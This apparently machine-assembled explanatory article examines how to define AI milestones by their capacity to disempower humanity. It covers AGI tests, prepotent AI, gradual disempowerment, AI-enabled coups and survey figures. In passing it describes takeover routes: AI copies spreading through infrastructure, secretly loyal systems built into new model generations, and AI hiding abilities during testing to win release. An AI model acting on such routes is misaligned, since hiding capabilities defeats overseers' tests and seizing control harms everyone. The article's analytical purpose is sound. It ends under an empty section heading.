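# Defining AI milestones by their capacity to disempower humanity

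## What these milestones are and how they differ from AGI

A disempowerment milestone is the point in AI development from which AI could take control of the world from humanity, if somebody used it for that purpose or if the AI itself were inclined to. Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, with or without extinction. It is usually called AI takeover when AI systems cause it by actively seizing power. Researchers have proposed such milestones under different names, and any AI that meets one can be called "disempowerment-capable AI".

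Before AI passes such a threshold, people are more or less safe from a takeover, whatever anyone attempts. Afterwards, they are safe only if nobody attempts one or the attempt happens to fail, so the date matters even if nothing happens on it. Most forecasts of advanced AI instead predict when machines will match human abilities. The two dates are easy to confuse because the established terms for advanced AI all sound as if they imply great power.

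### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky deliberately defined it by its effects, above all economic ones, rather than by how a system produces them. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might therefore qualify while lacking many abilities that people have.

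Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg suggested the phrase in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

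*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most measurable definition, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten components, from general knowledge to auditory processing, weights each at 10%, and adds up the scores. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The total measures breadth of skill. It deliberately excludes physical abilities, and no component tests whether a system could prevail against people who wanted to stop it.

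Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Because it is defined by superiority over people, it is closer to the question of control than the other two, and Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, accept that superintelligence would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival. But they object that Bostrom's argument seems to rely on the AI behaving roughly like a rational agent, and that an AI could pose that threat without being superintelligent. Someone who waits for superintelligence may therefore recognize the danger too late.

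### Two cases where the terms fail

Suppose a company builds a system that earns full marks on all ten components of the AGI test, but needs so much hardware that the world's data centres can run only four hundred copies, each working at about the speed of a person. The system is AGI by definition, but its copies are equivalent to four hundred well-educated adults with no army, who have no evident way of overpowering eight billion people. If hardware became cheap enough to run four hundred million copies, the system's AGI score would stay the same, but we could no longer be as confident that the copies couldn't overpower humanity.

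Suppose instead that a program is good only at finding flaws in the software of industrial controllers and using them to copy itself. It cannot hold a conversation and would score close to zero on a measure of AGI. Within an afternoon it has spread to most of the world's power stations, waterworks and chip factories, and it changes faster than engineers can write repairs. Critch and Krueger make the same point with the example of a virus, which can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem.

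The hypothetical program would not count as disempowering humanity if the damage it caused were only temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a communications failure, a financial collapse or even an unprecedented global disaster is not yet a permanent loss, and that evidence for one step of a pathway is not evidence for the rest. Because people repair power grids, the program would have to reinfect every rebuilt machine indefinitely, and it is an open question whether any narrow system could do that. But the scenario does not logically require the system to be general, let alone superintelligent.

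Transformative AI doesn't match these milestones either. Under Karnofsky's short definition, a system qualifies based on its actual effects, so an AI that could take over the world but never tried might not qualify. An AI that transformed medicine and energy would qualify, even if any government could quickly switch it off.

Writers whose arguments require an AGI that can dominate humanity have to assume that capacity separately. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether aligning AGI with human goals makes its misuse more dangerous, builds its argument on an AGI and then stipulates that this AGI is able to dominate humanity. The stipulation would be unnecessary if generality implied dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues, who approach AGI through measurement, also accept that the two are separate. They list several strategically important kinds of AI that may arrive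 before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and "self-sustaining" AI, which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Self-sustaining AI comes closest to a disempowerment milestone but falls short of one, since a system might protect itself very well without interfering in humanity's decisions.

### Turing and Wiener

The worry that machines could take control is much older than the terms for these milestones. Turing (1951) raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In his account, machines take control through superior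 intellect, and he does not discuss in this passage what people might do about it in the meantime.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought the public was wrong to laugh at the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind. His own argument does not require a machine to be more intelligent than its makers. He observed that machines already acted much faster than people on a limited range of tasks. People may eventually be able to understand any machine, but possibly only long after it has finished its task. Human control works by feedback, so a person has to learn what is happening before he can correct it.

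A working off switch is therefore not enough, because the operator must also know in time to use it. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory may learn that he should have stopped production six months ago only after the unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him. The dangerous machine is one whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene".

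Wiener's evidence was thin, consisting largely of draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. Losing at draughts does not show that people would lose control of anything else. He also expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time. He went beyond Turing by framing the danger as a question of how the machine's speed compares with the speed at which people can notice and respond, and whether they can undo what it has done.

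Sienicki and Sienicki give a modern version of that comparison in symbols. Let C_AI(t) stand for the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

There is no agreed scale for either quantity, as they admit, so the formula yields no number, and a growing gap need not mean that control has failed. The formula is still useful because it shows that the gap can widen when the second term falls, a possibility that talk of AGI obscures. A government that dismantles its monitoring, or an industry that hands more decisions to its existing systems, could bring a disempowerment milestone closer without anyone training a better model.

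### Five things a definition must state

The phrase "AI that could disempower humanity" is so vague that two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI and still predict dates decades apart. A usable definition has to specify five things.

1. Which system, or which group of systems? It may be one running copy of a model, every copy of that model, or all the AI in the world. Critch and Krueger take the widest view: by an AI system they mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. A wider group usually means an earlier date, unless some of its members are working on the human side.

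2. Against which defences? A system from 2035 would meet far less resistance in the world of 2020 than in its own year, when people may have better security and other AI systems to help them. A forecaster who holds today's defences fixed is answering an easier question, and will tend to get an earlier date.

3. In what setting? The same model is a different prospect on a sealed test machine and inside a company with passwords, money and laboratory equipment at its disposal. Sienicki and Sienicki count autonomy, outside access and the ability to persist as conditions separate from capability.

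4. To what end state? Their own list has three: the extinction of the species, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of influence over civilisation's course, which people might live through in good health and material comfort. An argument that AI could bring about one of these does not establish the others.

5. With what probability of success? "Could" covers a chance of one in a million and a near certainty alike.

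A definition that settles all five might start by supposing that all running copies of one company's best model tried to permanently end human control over governments and armed forces. They would have the access they have in ordinary commercial use, and people would resist with whatever they had at the time. The milestone is reached by the end of a given year if the copies would by then have at least an even chance of succeeding. Two people who disagree about when that will happen are then disagreeing about facts rather than about what the milestone means. Changing any one part of the definition can also change the date. Lowering the required chance from one in two to one in a hundred makes the milestone come sooner, while putting the copies on sealed machines makes it come later, perhaps much later.

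Published definitions specify some of the five precisely and leave others vague. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI strictly requires irreversibility: no group of humans could stop or reverse its transforming effects on the Earth. The definition of takeover-capable AI emphasizes probability, requiring a substantial chance that the AI would take over if it tried. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 blog post, recommended "prepotent" over "generally intelligent" and "superintelligent" as a more useful term for understanding the risks.

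### Who uses such milestones

Forecasters need precise definitions because small differences in wording can move forecast dates a long way. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour. A disempowerment milestone is even more sensitive to wording than AGI because it has no standard test, and only an actual takeover would conclusively prove that an AI was capable of one.

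People who plan safety work use the milestone as a deadline for having working methods to oversee and contain AI. A planner who uses AGI as the deadline instead may prepare for the wrong year, too early in the example of the four hundred copies and too late in the example of the spreading program. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when its effects on society become visible. They advise timing safety and security measures to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used, while policy on jobs and schools can wait for the economic effects. Transformative AI is judged by its effects, so it comes too late in that sequence to serve as a safety deadline.

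AI companies already set similar limits on a smaller scale. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for stricter protection when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not it counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues attribute this choice to the possibility that systems well short of AGI could pose serious risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biological research.

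The definition a government uses can determine its policy. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. A legal limit also needs to be based on something officials can check in advance, and the capacity to disempower humanity is hard to inspect. The computing power used to train a model is easier to observe, but Sarma and colleagues call it a crude substitute because it does not determine what a system can do, and developers can adjust their designs to stay just under the limit.

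## Deciding what counts as humanity being disempowered

A disempowerment milestone should first define its end state. An AI that could kill everyone may be a very different system from one that could rule everyone, and people might lose their say in the future without any AI trying to do either. The word "power" can also cause confusion, because people won't necessarily lose power if AI systems gain a great deal of it.

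### Power to act and power over people

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which money or a new energy technology provides. "Power over" is the ability to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't. It can be harmless, as when a good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls power over people "domination" when it is illegitimate.

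The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and resources help with almost any goal. This supports only the claim that AI systems will gain power to act, which they can do without anyone else losing power. One party's gain is necessarily another's loss only when the power in question is domination, so combining the two claims does not show that people will lose power.

Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich while patients become healthy. Suppose an AI system finds the cure instead, and the company that runs it lets it spend a tenth of the revenue as it likes. Five years later, the system controls billions of dollars, and millions of people who would have died can work, travel and vote. Both the system and the patients have gained power to act, and nobody has lost any. Now suppose the system spends its billions on electricity in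 a region where supply cannot grow quickly, so hospitals there have to ration theirs. People have now lost something because the system bought a scarce resource, not simply because it was wealthy.

An argument that AI power will disempower people must therefore also explain how the first leads to the second. Bales explains that AI systems might take resources people need, or use their power to control people or make the world less habitable. He thinks the most radical outcomes depend largely on whether some systems have goals that extend far into the future and can absorb unlimited resources. A system whose only goal is to advise on one stock trade in the next minute would gain little from taking over farmland. Whether AI systems will develop such far-reaching goals is an unsettled empirical question, and he considers the existing arguments speculative.

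Besides domination, Bales describes two ways for people to lose power. Incapacitation means they can no longer build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still live well. In his most extreme case, humans flourish and keep most of the Earth, but AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and humans have a say in almost nothing that happens.

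Bales leaves it somewhat open whether that case is disempowerment, but a definition of the milestone has to settle the question. If disempowerment means losing the ability to decide one's own future, that case should not count, provided that people's control of the Earth is secure. The case is much harder to classify if the AI systems merely tolerate human self-government and could end it whenever they liked.

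Disempowerment is harder to define because of an idea Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that someone who is able to control you already dominates you, even if he never does so. If a milestone counted this kind of domination as disempowerment, humanity would be disempowered as soon as AI became able to take over, and the capacity would be the same as the event. Bales concentrates on control that AI systems actually exercise. A milestone that measures capacity has to define its end state by exercised control too, or it will be circular.

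### What each end state would take

Extinction is the clearest end state and the only one that is permanent by its nature. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the death of every living human, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count. An AI that could wreck every global institution would still need a way to reach survivors who were widely scattered and, in some places, depended little on modern infrastructure. A milestone that counts only extinction is therefore hard to reach, and it could come long after people had lost any say in what happens to them.

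In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, humanity survives without control only if people lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough if people can still replace the machines or change their instructions. People would see that they had lost influence long before anybody could be sure the loss was permanent. Whoever held control would also have to keep defeating attempts to recover it.

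AI systems would also need a reason to rule people directly. Bales points out that a system might want human labour or fear human interference, but a sufficiently advanced system would have little use for the labour and little to fear. Domination may therefore require a middle range of ability, enough to control people but not so much that controlling them is pointless. Even within that range, trade might take fewer resources and be safer than force. These considerations don't protect people from a system that wants the land and energy they depend on, since it can take those without ruling them.

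An irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to restore the organisation, industry and technology that a viable civilisation needs. The AI that caused it need not survive it or ever have been able to govern anyone. Permanence is the difficult part, because survivors would have to rebuild only enough capacity for a viable future, not today's institutions, and a collapse that lasted for centuries might still be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Because survivors might still govern themselves, however poorly, a milestone writer should list collapse as a separate outcome, not as a kind of lost control.

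A partial or regional loss is much easier to bring about. One country's population might lose all say in its government while the rest of the world was unaffected. That population might later regain control, perhaps with outside help, so this should not count as disempowering humanity unless the loss spreads and lasts.

Some writers will want to count any permanent end state. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, the event to forecast is then

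E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency,

which means that at least one of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human agency occurs. The three can overlap, so a forecaster can't simply add the probabilities. Suppose she gives extinction 2%, collapse 1% and loss of agency 6%. The combined probability could be as low as 6%, if the two smaller risks fall entirely within the largest, or as high as 9%, if no two of them ever occur together. Two forecasters could agree on all three numbers and still disagree about the total.

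### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, more importantly, because none of them can run without people. If AI removes that dependence, deliberate steering becomes weaker too.

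Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Pay for labour has been about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, wages will disappear, and so will most people's spending unless there is redistribution on an unprecedented scale. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision may also lose business to one that doesn't.

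Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human followers to spread. A creed that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such a creed alive without human followers, which would remove a limit on how harmful it could become.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future in which states rely on AI instead with states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' cooperation less and can become less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less, and might be able to stop a revolt before it began.

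The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would keep households solvent, but they would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it addresses an economic problem by relying more on politics, which AI is also weakening.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Suppose household income doubles over thirty years while the whole economy grows fortyfold. People can buy twice as much, but they are relatively disempowered because their income as a share of the economy has fallen to a twentieth of what it was. If AI-run firms then bid up the price of land and energy to four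 times its old level, the doubled income buys only half as much of either as before, and the poorest households become absolutely disempowered as they struggle to meet basic needs.

The relative form is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They concede that a culture run largely by AI would not obviously be bad in itself. A smaller share becomes disempowerment, in the sense used here, when people can no longer reverse the trend even if they agree that they want to. A group with 5% of an economy may still be able to change its laws, so a smaller share alone is not enough.

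A definition that requires an attempted takeover misses this route altogether. Every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asked, and none might be capable of defeating an army. A forecaster who asks whether AI would win if it tried to seize control could truthfully answer "no" every year while people lost their influence anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki's arithmetic shows where the omission occurs. If C is an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, then

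P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term, and a forecaster who models only catastrophes has set that term to zero without saying so.

A serious objection to the gradual story is that people might notice what was happening and stop it, especially since their governments, markets and cultures can check one another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between these systems can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same reason to lobby against limits. The reply shows that checks can fail, but not that they all will, or that people could never restore them.

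The economic evidence also gives the argument too little support. Labour's share of income stayed near 60% through a century of automation, which suggests that people find new work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI may replace human thinking in general. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future AI that historical figures can't confirm. If wages collapse but people still own the AI companies and can direct them, power moves from workers to shareholders, and some humans remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may in practice make the owners' decisions too, because the work will be too fast and complex to oversee.

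A milestone can cover gradual disempowerment as well as takeover if it includes a second test of whether people could still realistically take consequential decisions back from AI systems if most of them wanted to. This depends on how much institutions rely on AI as well as on what the best model can do, so it can't be determined by testing a model alone.

### When a few people seize power

The shareholder case raises the question of whether humanity is disempowered if only a very few people are in control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, begins from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey them and officials to turn up for work. AI that could do those jobs would remove that need, so a single person might be able to stage a coup.

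Forethought describes three developments that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into each new generation, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or break into military networks. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack, and it says the danger depends on AI far more advanced than that of early 2025.

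A coup in one country is a regional loss and should not count. Forethought gives two reasons why the loss might not stay regional. Rapid progress could give the leading AI country so large an advantage that whoever controlled that country could effectively control the rest of the world. The ruler could also use AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals far into the future, so opponents could not just wait for him to die.

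Definitions differ on whether a worldwide and lasting regime of this kind would count as disempowering humanity. It would not meet Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, because even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" are human influence over civilisation. But he also says at the start of the same paper that a group using AI to seize power would disempower all other humans.

Humanity should count as disempowered when a person or group uses AI systems to seize lasting control over everyone else. Otherwise, if one person permanently took every decision away from eight billion others, humanity would still count as deciding its own future. But this should not be called an AI takeover, since the AI systems would be serving somebody else's bid for power. The test should be whether everyone outside the ruling group has lost any realistic means of removing it, because a rule about the group's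 size would be arbitrary.

Counting such regimes will usually bring the milestone forward, because a president or the head of an AI company already has authority, money and access, so the AI has less to accomplish than it would alone. Under this definition, aligning AI, in the sense of making it pursue the goals people give it, does not remove the danger. Forethought points out that people could align AI systems either to one person or to the public good. If alignment failed unnoticed, AI systems might later seize power from the leaders of a successful coup. A forecaster should publish separate probabilities for takeover by people using AI and takeover by AI itself, as well as the total, because the first calls for checks on leaders and the second for control of the AI.

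### What surveys have asked

The best-known survey question on the subject combines several of these end states. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general version of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

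AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

Across the question's three versions, 1,489 people answered and the mean was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version. Unless nearly everyone received the general version, the other two together must also have averaged about 18%, though one could have been well above that and the other well below. The differences between versions apparently affected the overall average much less than wording affects forecasts of dates.

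The median has doubled since 2023, but opinion may have changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The pooled median only just reached 10%, since 51% of respondents across the three versions gave a probability of at least that. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large probabilities, with 26% of respondents putting the risk at 25% or more.

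These figures don't show how likely respondents thought each end state was. Someone who gives extinction 9% and survival without control 1% answers "10%", and so does someone who believes the reverse. It is also unclear from the question whether a human dictator armed with AI would count as "disempowerment of humanity". The figures are also easy to confuse with forecasts of extinction alone. Smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. That is a gloomier view than the survey's median respondent expressed, although the numbers look the same.

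The general public gives different answers about destruction and loss of control when asked about each separately. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least one respondent in ten therefore thought loss of control likely but not destruction. YouGov did not ask whether the loss of control would be permanent, so the 63% figure does not show how many people expect disempowerment.

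## Prepotent AI, a threshold defined by irreversibility

A milestone can avoid some disputes about end states if it depends on whether people could undo an AI's effects, whatever those are. Critch and Krueger took this approach in 2020, calling an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a manner "at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity". In English, "prepotent" means very powerful or predominant. The equivalent words in several Romance languages can mean despotic, which is narrower than they intend, since an AI could meet their definition while treating people kindly.

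### What the two clauses require

The impact clause requires effects at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Read literally, this is a higher bar than Karnofsky's for transformative AI, which only has to match one of those revolutions. Yet Critch and Krueger say their clause roughly corresponds to his definition, and Critch used the lower bar in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the report. Forecasters need to specify which reading they are using, because the literal one could lead to a later date.

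The unstoppability clause requires that no group of humans alive at the time, up to the whole species, could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that it should end. The group can use any tools people have at that point, so the clause becomes harder for an AI to meet as defences improve. An AI is not prepotent if people can either stop or reverse the change, so stopping it is enough even if they can't restore the world as it was.

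Changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it. Suppose AI-run industry is spreading across the continents and people can persuade it to build on deserts before farmland. They may save many lives that way, but they still can't return to a world without it. If steering counted as stopping, an AI that no one could stop would escape the definition whenever people could influence some minor detail of what it built. The rule also treats whether humanity can go back as a separate question from whether the result is good.

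Critch and Krueger use "system" broadly, so many machines can meet the definition together even if none of them would alone. In the interview, Critch compares a single AI system to a strawberry on toast and AI technology to jam. A company may be right that its one system doesn't threaten civilisation, but others will soon copy and modify it until it has spread everywhere. Critch and Krueger expect any powerful system to spread quickly, since its makers can sell copies and rival researchers will want to reproduce it.

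Critch and Krueger's main example is an economy of companies that run themselves. Idealists might found the first ones to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and later ones might take up mining, oil drilling and forestry to supply the rest with raw materials. Once the companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, people could no longer influence them through trade. Critch and Krueger say that this could make the machine economy prepotent, with no one in particular responsible for its safety. But the companies would also have to be able to defend themselves, or people would have to be unable to live without them. Otherwise, people with nothing to sell could still occupy the mines and cut the power lines if they all agreed to.

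### Three capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger describe three kinds of capability that might make an AI prepotent. One is technological autonomy, which an AI has if it is better at original science and engineering than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals put together. Such an AI might design a prepotent AI, or expand its own research and industry until people could no more contend with them than wild animals can contend with ours. In the interview, Critch gives the example of a small factory that builds more small factories, invents its own materials and does its own mining. If such factories also built weapons to protect themselves, people who decided to shut them down might find themselves targeted by nuclear missiles.

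Replication speed is an AI's ability to copy itself and use up the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. The copies would not need much intelligence, just as a virus does not need much to destroy a large organism. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he found replication speed less plausible than technological autonomy. He did not know how hard such a system would be to build, because it might depend on nanotechnology.

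Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as evidence that language can do harm on this scale, attributing it in large part to one man's influential words at a time of geopolitical unrest. In Critch's scenario, an AI wins public office and negotiates agreements between nations that make its plans hard to oppose. Whenever people try to organise against it, it uses threats and offers to divide them again.

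Social acumen is hard to reconcile with the unstoppability clause. An AI that could only persuade people would lose if everyone agreed to stop it and acted together, because nobody would carry out its orders. It would have to use its influence to gain something that agreement can't undo, such as command of automated weapons. Critch seems to read the clause more loosely, since in his example everybody wants the AI to stop but people can't coordinate for long enough to stop it. That reading would also cover many technologies that people fail to control because of their own quarrels. A reasonable compromise is to count a failure to coordinate only when the AI causes it.

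Because an AI could be dangerous with only these narrower capabilities, Critch and Krueger do not start from superintelligence, which requires more. They look instead for "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of abilities that would be enough. In its announcement *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Critch worked, calls prepotence a weaker property than superintelligence and more likely to occur first.

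Prepotence is only roughly a weaker condition than superintelligence. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* asks whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent is a meaningful idea. It is, because superintelligence is defined by intellectual ability and prepotence by what deployment would do to the world. A superintelligent adviser that runs in one building, and that its operators can and would unplug, isn't prepotent. It might not stay that way for long, but that is a prediction about its behavior and doesn't follow from the definitions.

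### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger place prepotent AI inside the larger category of transformative AI. In the interview, Critch imagines an AI that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that fossil fuels become unnecessary and countries depend less on one another for energy. This AI would be transformative, but people could end its business by agreeing not to answer the door.

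Misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger also call it unsurvivable AI. They use survival as the dividing line because almost everyone wants humanity to continue, while people disagree about whose values an AI should serve. Critch preferred "unsurvivable" as the main term, but some early readers of the report liked "misaligned" better.

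A drawback of this choice is that an AI that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not count as misaligned. The wider category, prepotent AI, is therefore better for forecasting disempowerment, though even that is not a perfect match. An AI that irreversibly altered the climate and then shut itself down would be prepotent, even though people could still govern themselves afterward.

Critch and Krueger use "deployment event" for two things: the release of an AI that is already past a threshold, and the moment when an AI already in use crosses it. They treat the two alike because people lose the same control either way. Since each category lies inside the one before, the events can only happen in one order, although two or all three may coincide:

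T_trans ≤ T_prep ≤ T_MPAI.

After T_trans, a very large change will take place, but people might still be able to stop or reverse it. After T_prep, they can no longer do either, though they might be able to steer it. After T_MPAI, they can no longer prevent their own extinction, even if it is many years away. Critch and Krueger also allow for "extinctive" AI, which leads humanity to die out even though people could have saved themselves at every step.

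An AI already in use can become prepotent in several ways. In one example, Group A deploys a powerful system to manage machine-learning work online, but the system lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm that supplies this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Neither group has built a prepotent AI, and perhaps neither has done anything unusual. Critch and Krueger compare the accumulation of such ingredients to pollution.

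A deployed AI system can become prepotent without changing, because prepotence depends on its power relative to humanity's. Critch and Krueger make a similar point about deployed systems becoming unsurvivable after a war or some other failure reduces people's ability to control them or withstand their effects. Suppose people could stop a system today only if engineers in sixty countries isolated their power grids within a week. If half of those countries later go to war or let their engineers' skills decay, the system may become unstoppable without an update.

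### Prepotence that nobody recognises

Developers might also deploy a prepotent AI without knowing it. They may not realize it is prepotent on release because they never tested for that or their tests were poor. Or it may become prepotent later, and they may not notice because they receive too little information about its effects, ignore the information they have, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

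Critch and Krueger think such an AI is especially likely to be unsurvivable because its developers will have chosen safety measures for a system with much less influence on the world. A team that expects its program to schedule deliveries for one company, for example, has no reason to check what would happen if the program controlled freight on every continent.

Testing becomes harder if the AI's behaviour hides what it can do, which can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a laboratory trains fifty versions of a model and discards every version that breaks out of its test environment. The remaining versions either can't break out or don't do so during tests, and the laboratory has no easy way to tell which. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn that it achieves its assigned goal more often when it hides abilities that would delay its release. Critch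 and Krueger conclude that recognising prepotence will take a rigorous scientific theory that allows for both accidental and strategic hiding, and they don't claim to have one.

### Why human fragility makes prepotence dangerous

A prepotent AI could be good for people, but Critch and Krueger argue that it would probably kill them unless someone took great care to prevent it. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore be fatal to them, as most planets would. Machines can tolerate a wider range of conditions, and engineers can already build ones that work under the sea, in space and on Mars. By definition, a prepotent AI changes the Earth on a global scale and nobody can stop it, so a change that is harmless at first can continue until it ruins something people need.

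Extinction can be likely even if each particular route to it is unlikely, because there are many routes. Suppose, for illustration, that human survival depends on twenty conditions, and that an unstoppable transformation has a one in ten chance of ruining each, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty remain intact is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so humanity has about an 88% chance of dying out. If careful design reduces the chance of ruining each condition to one in a thousand, the chance of extinction falls to about 2%.

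Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, objected that a generally intelligent AI should easily be able to keep people alive if it "wants" to, just as people could preserve deer habitats while making large changes to the environment. In his view, the risk depends on which AI systems people are likely to build. He thinks people will probably be fine if those systems try to do what humanity wants. But if many systems serve users with conflicting aims, their combined effect may be closer to random, which would strengthen the fragility argument.

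Critch and Krueger largely accept this. Their claim is about an AI deployed without any effort to make it safe for humanity. They say the risk depends on how much coordinated effort people make, but they don't estimate how much would be enough. They cite research on well-run organisations that have operated hazardous systems for decades without incident, but a prepotent AI would have to be safe indefinitely. A one in a thousand chance of fatal failure each year becomes about a 63% chance over a thousand years.

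*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the changes are random. It suggests that a superintelligence beyond human control might cover the planet with data centres and power plants, or capture the sunlight that life depends on. This clearly explains how humans would die, but only if the AI seeks almost unlimited resources, and Bales regards it as an open question whether it would. Arguments about oxygen and sunlight also apply less well to an AI that rules through persuasion, since it might transform every government without changing the atmosphere.

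### Applying the definition to four cases

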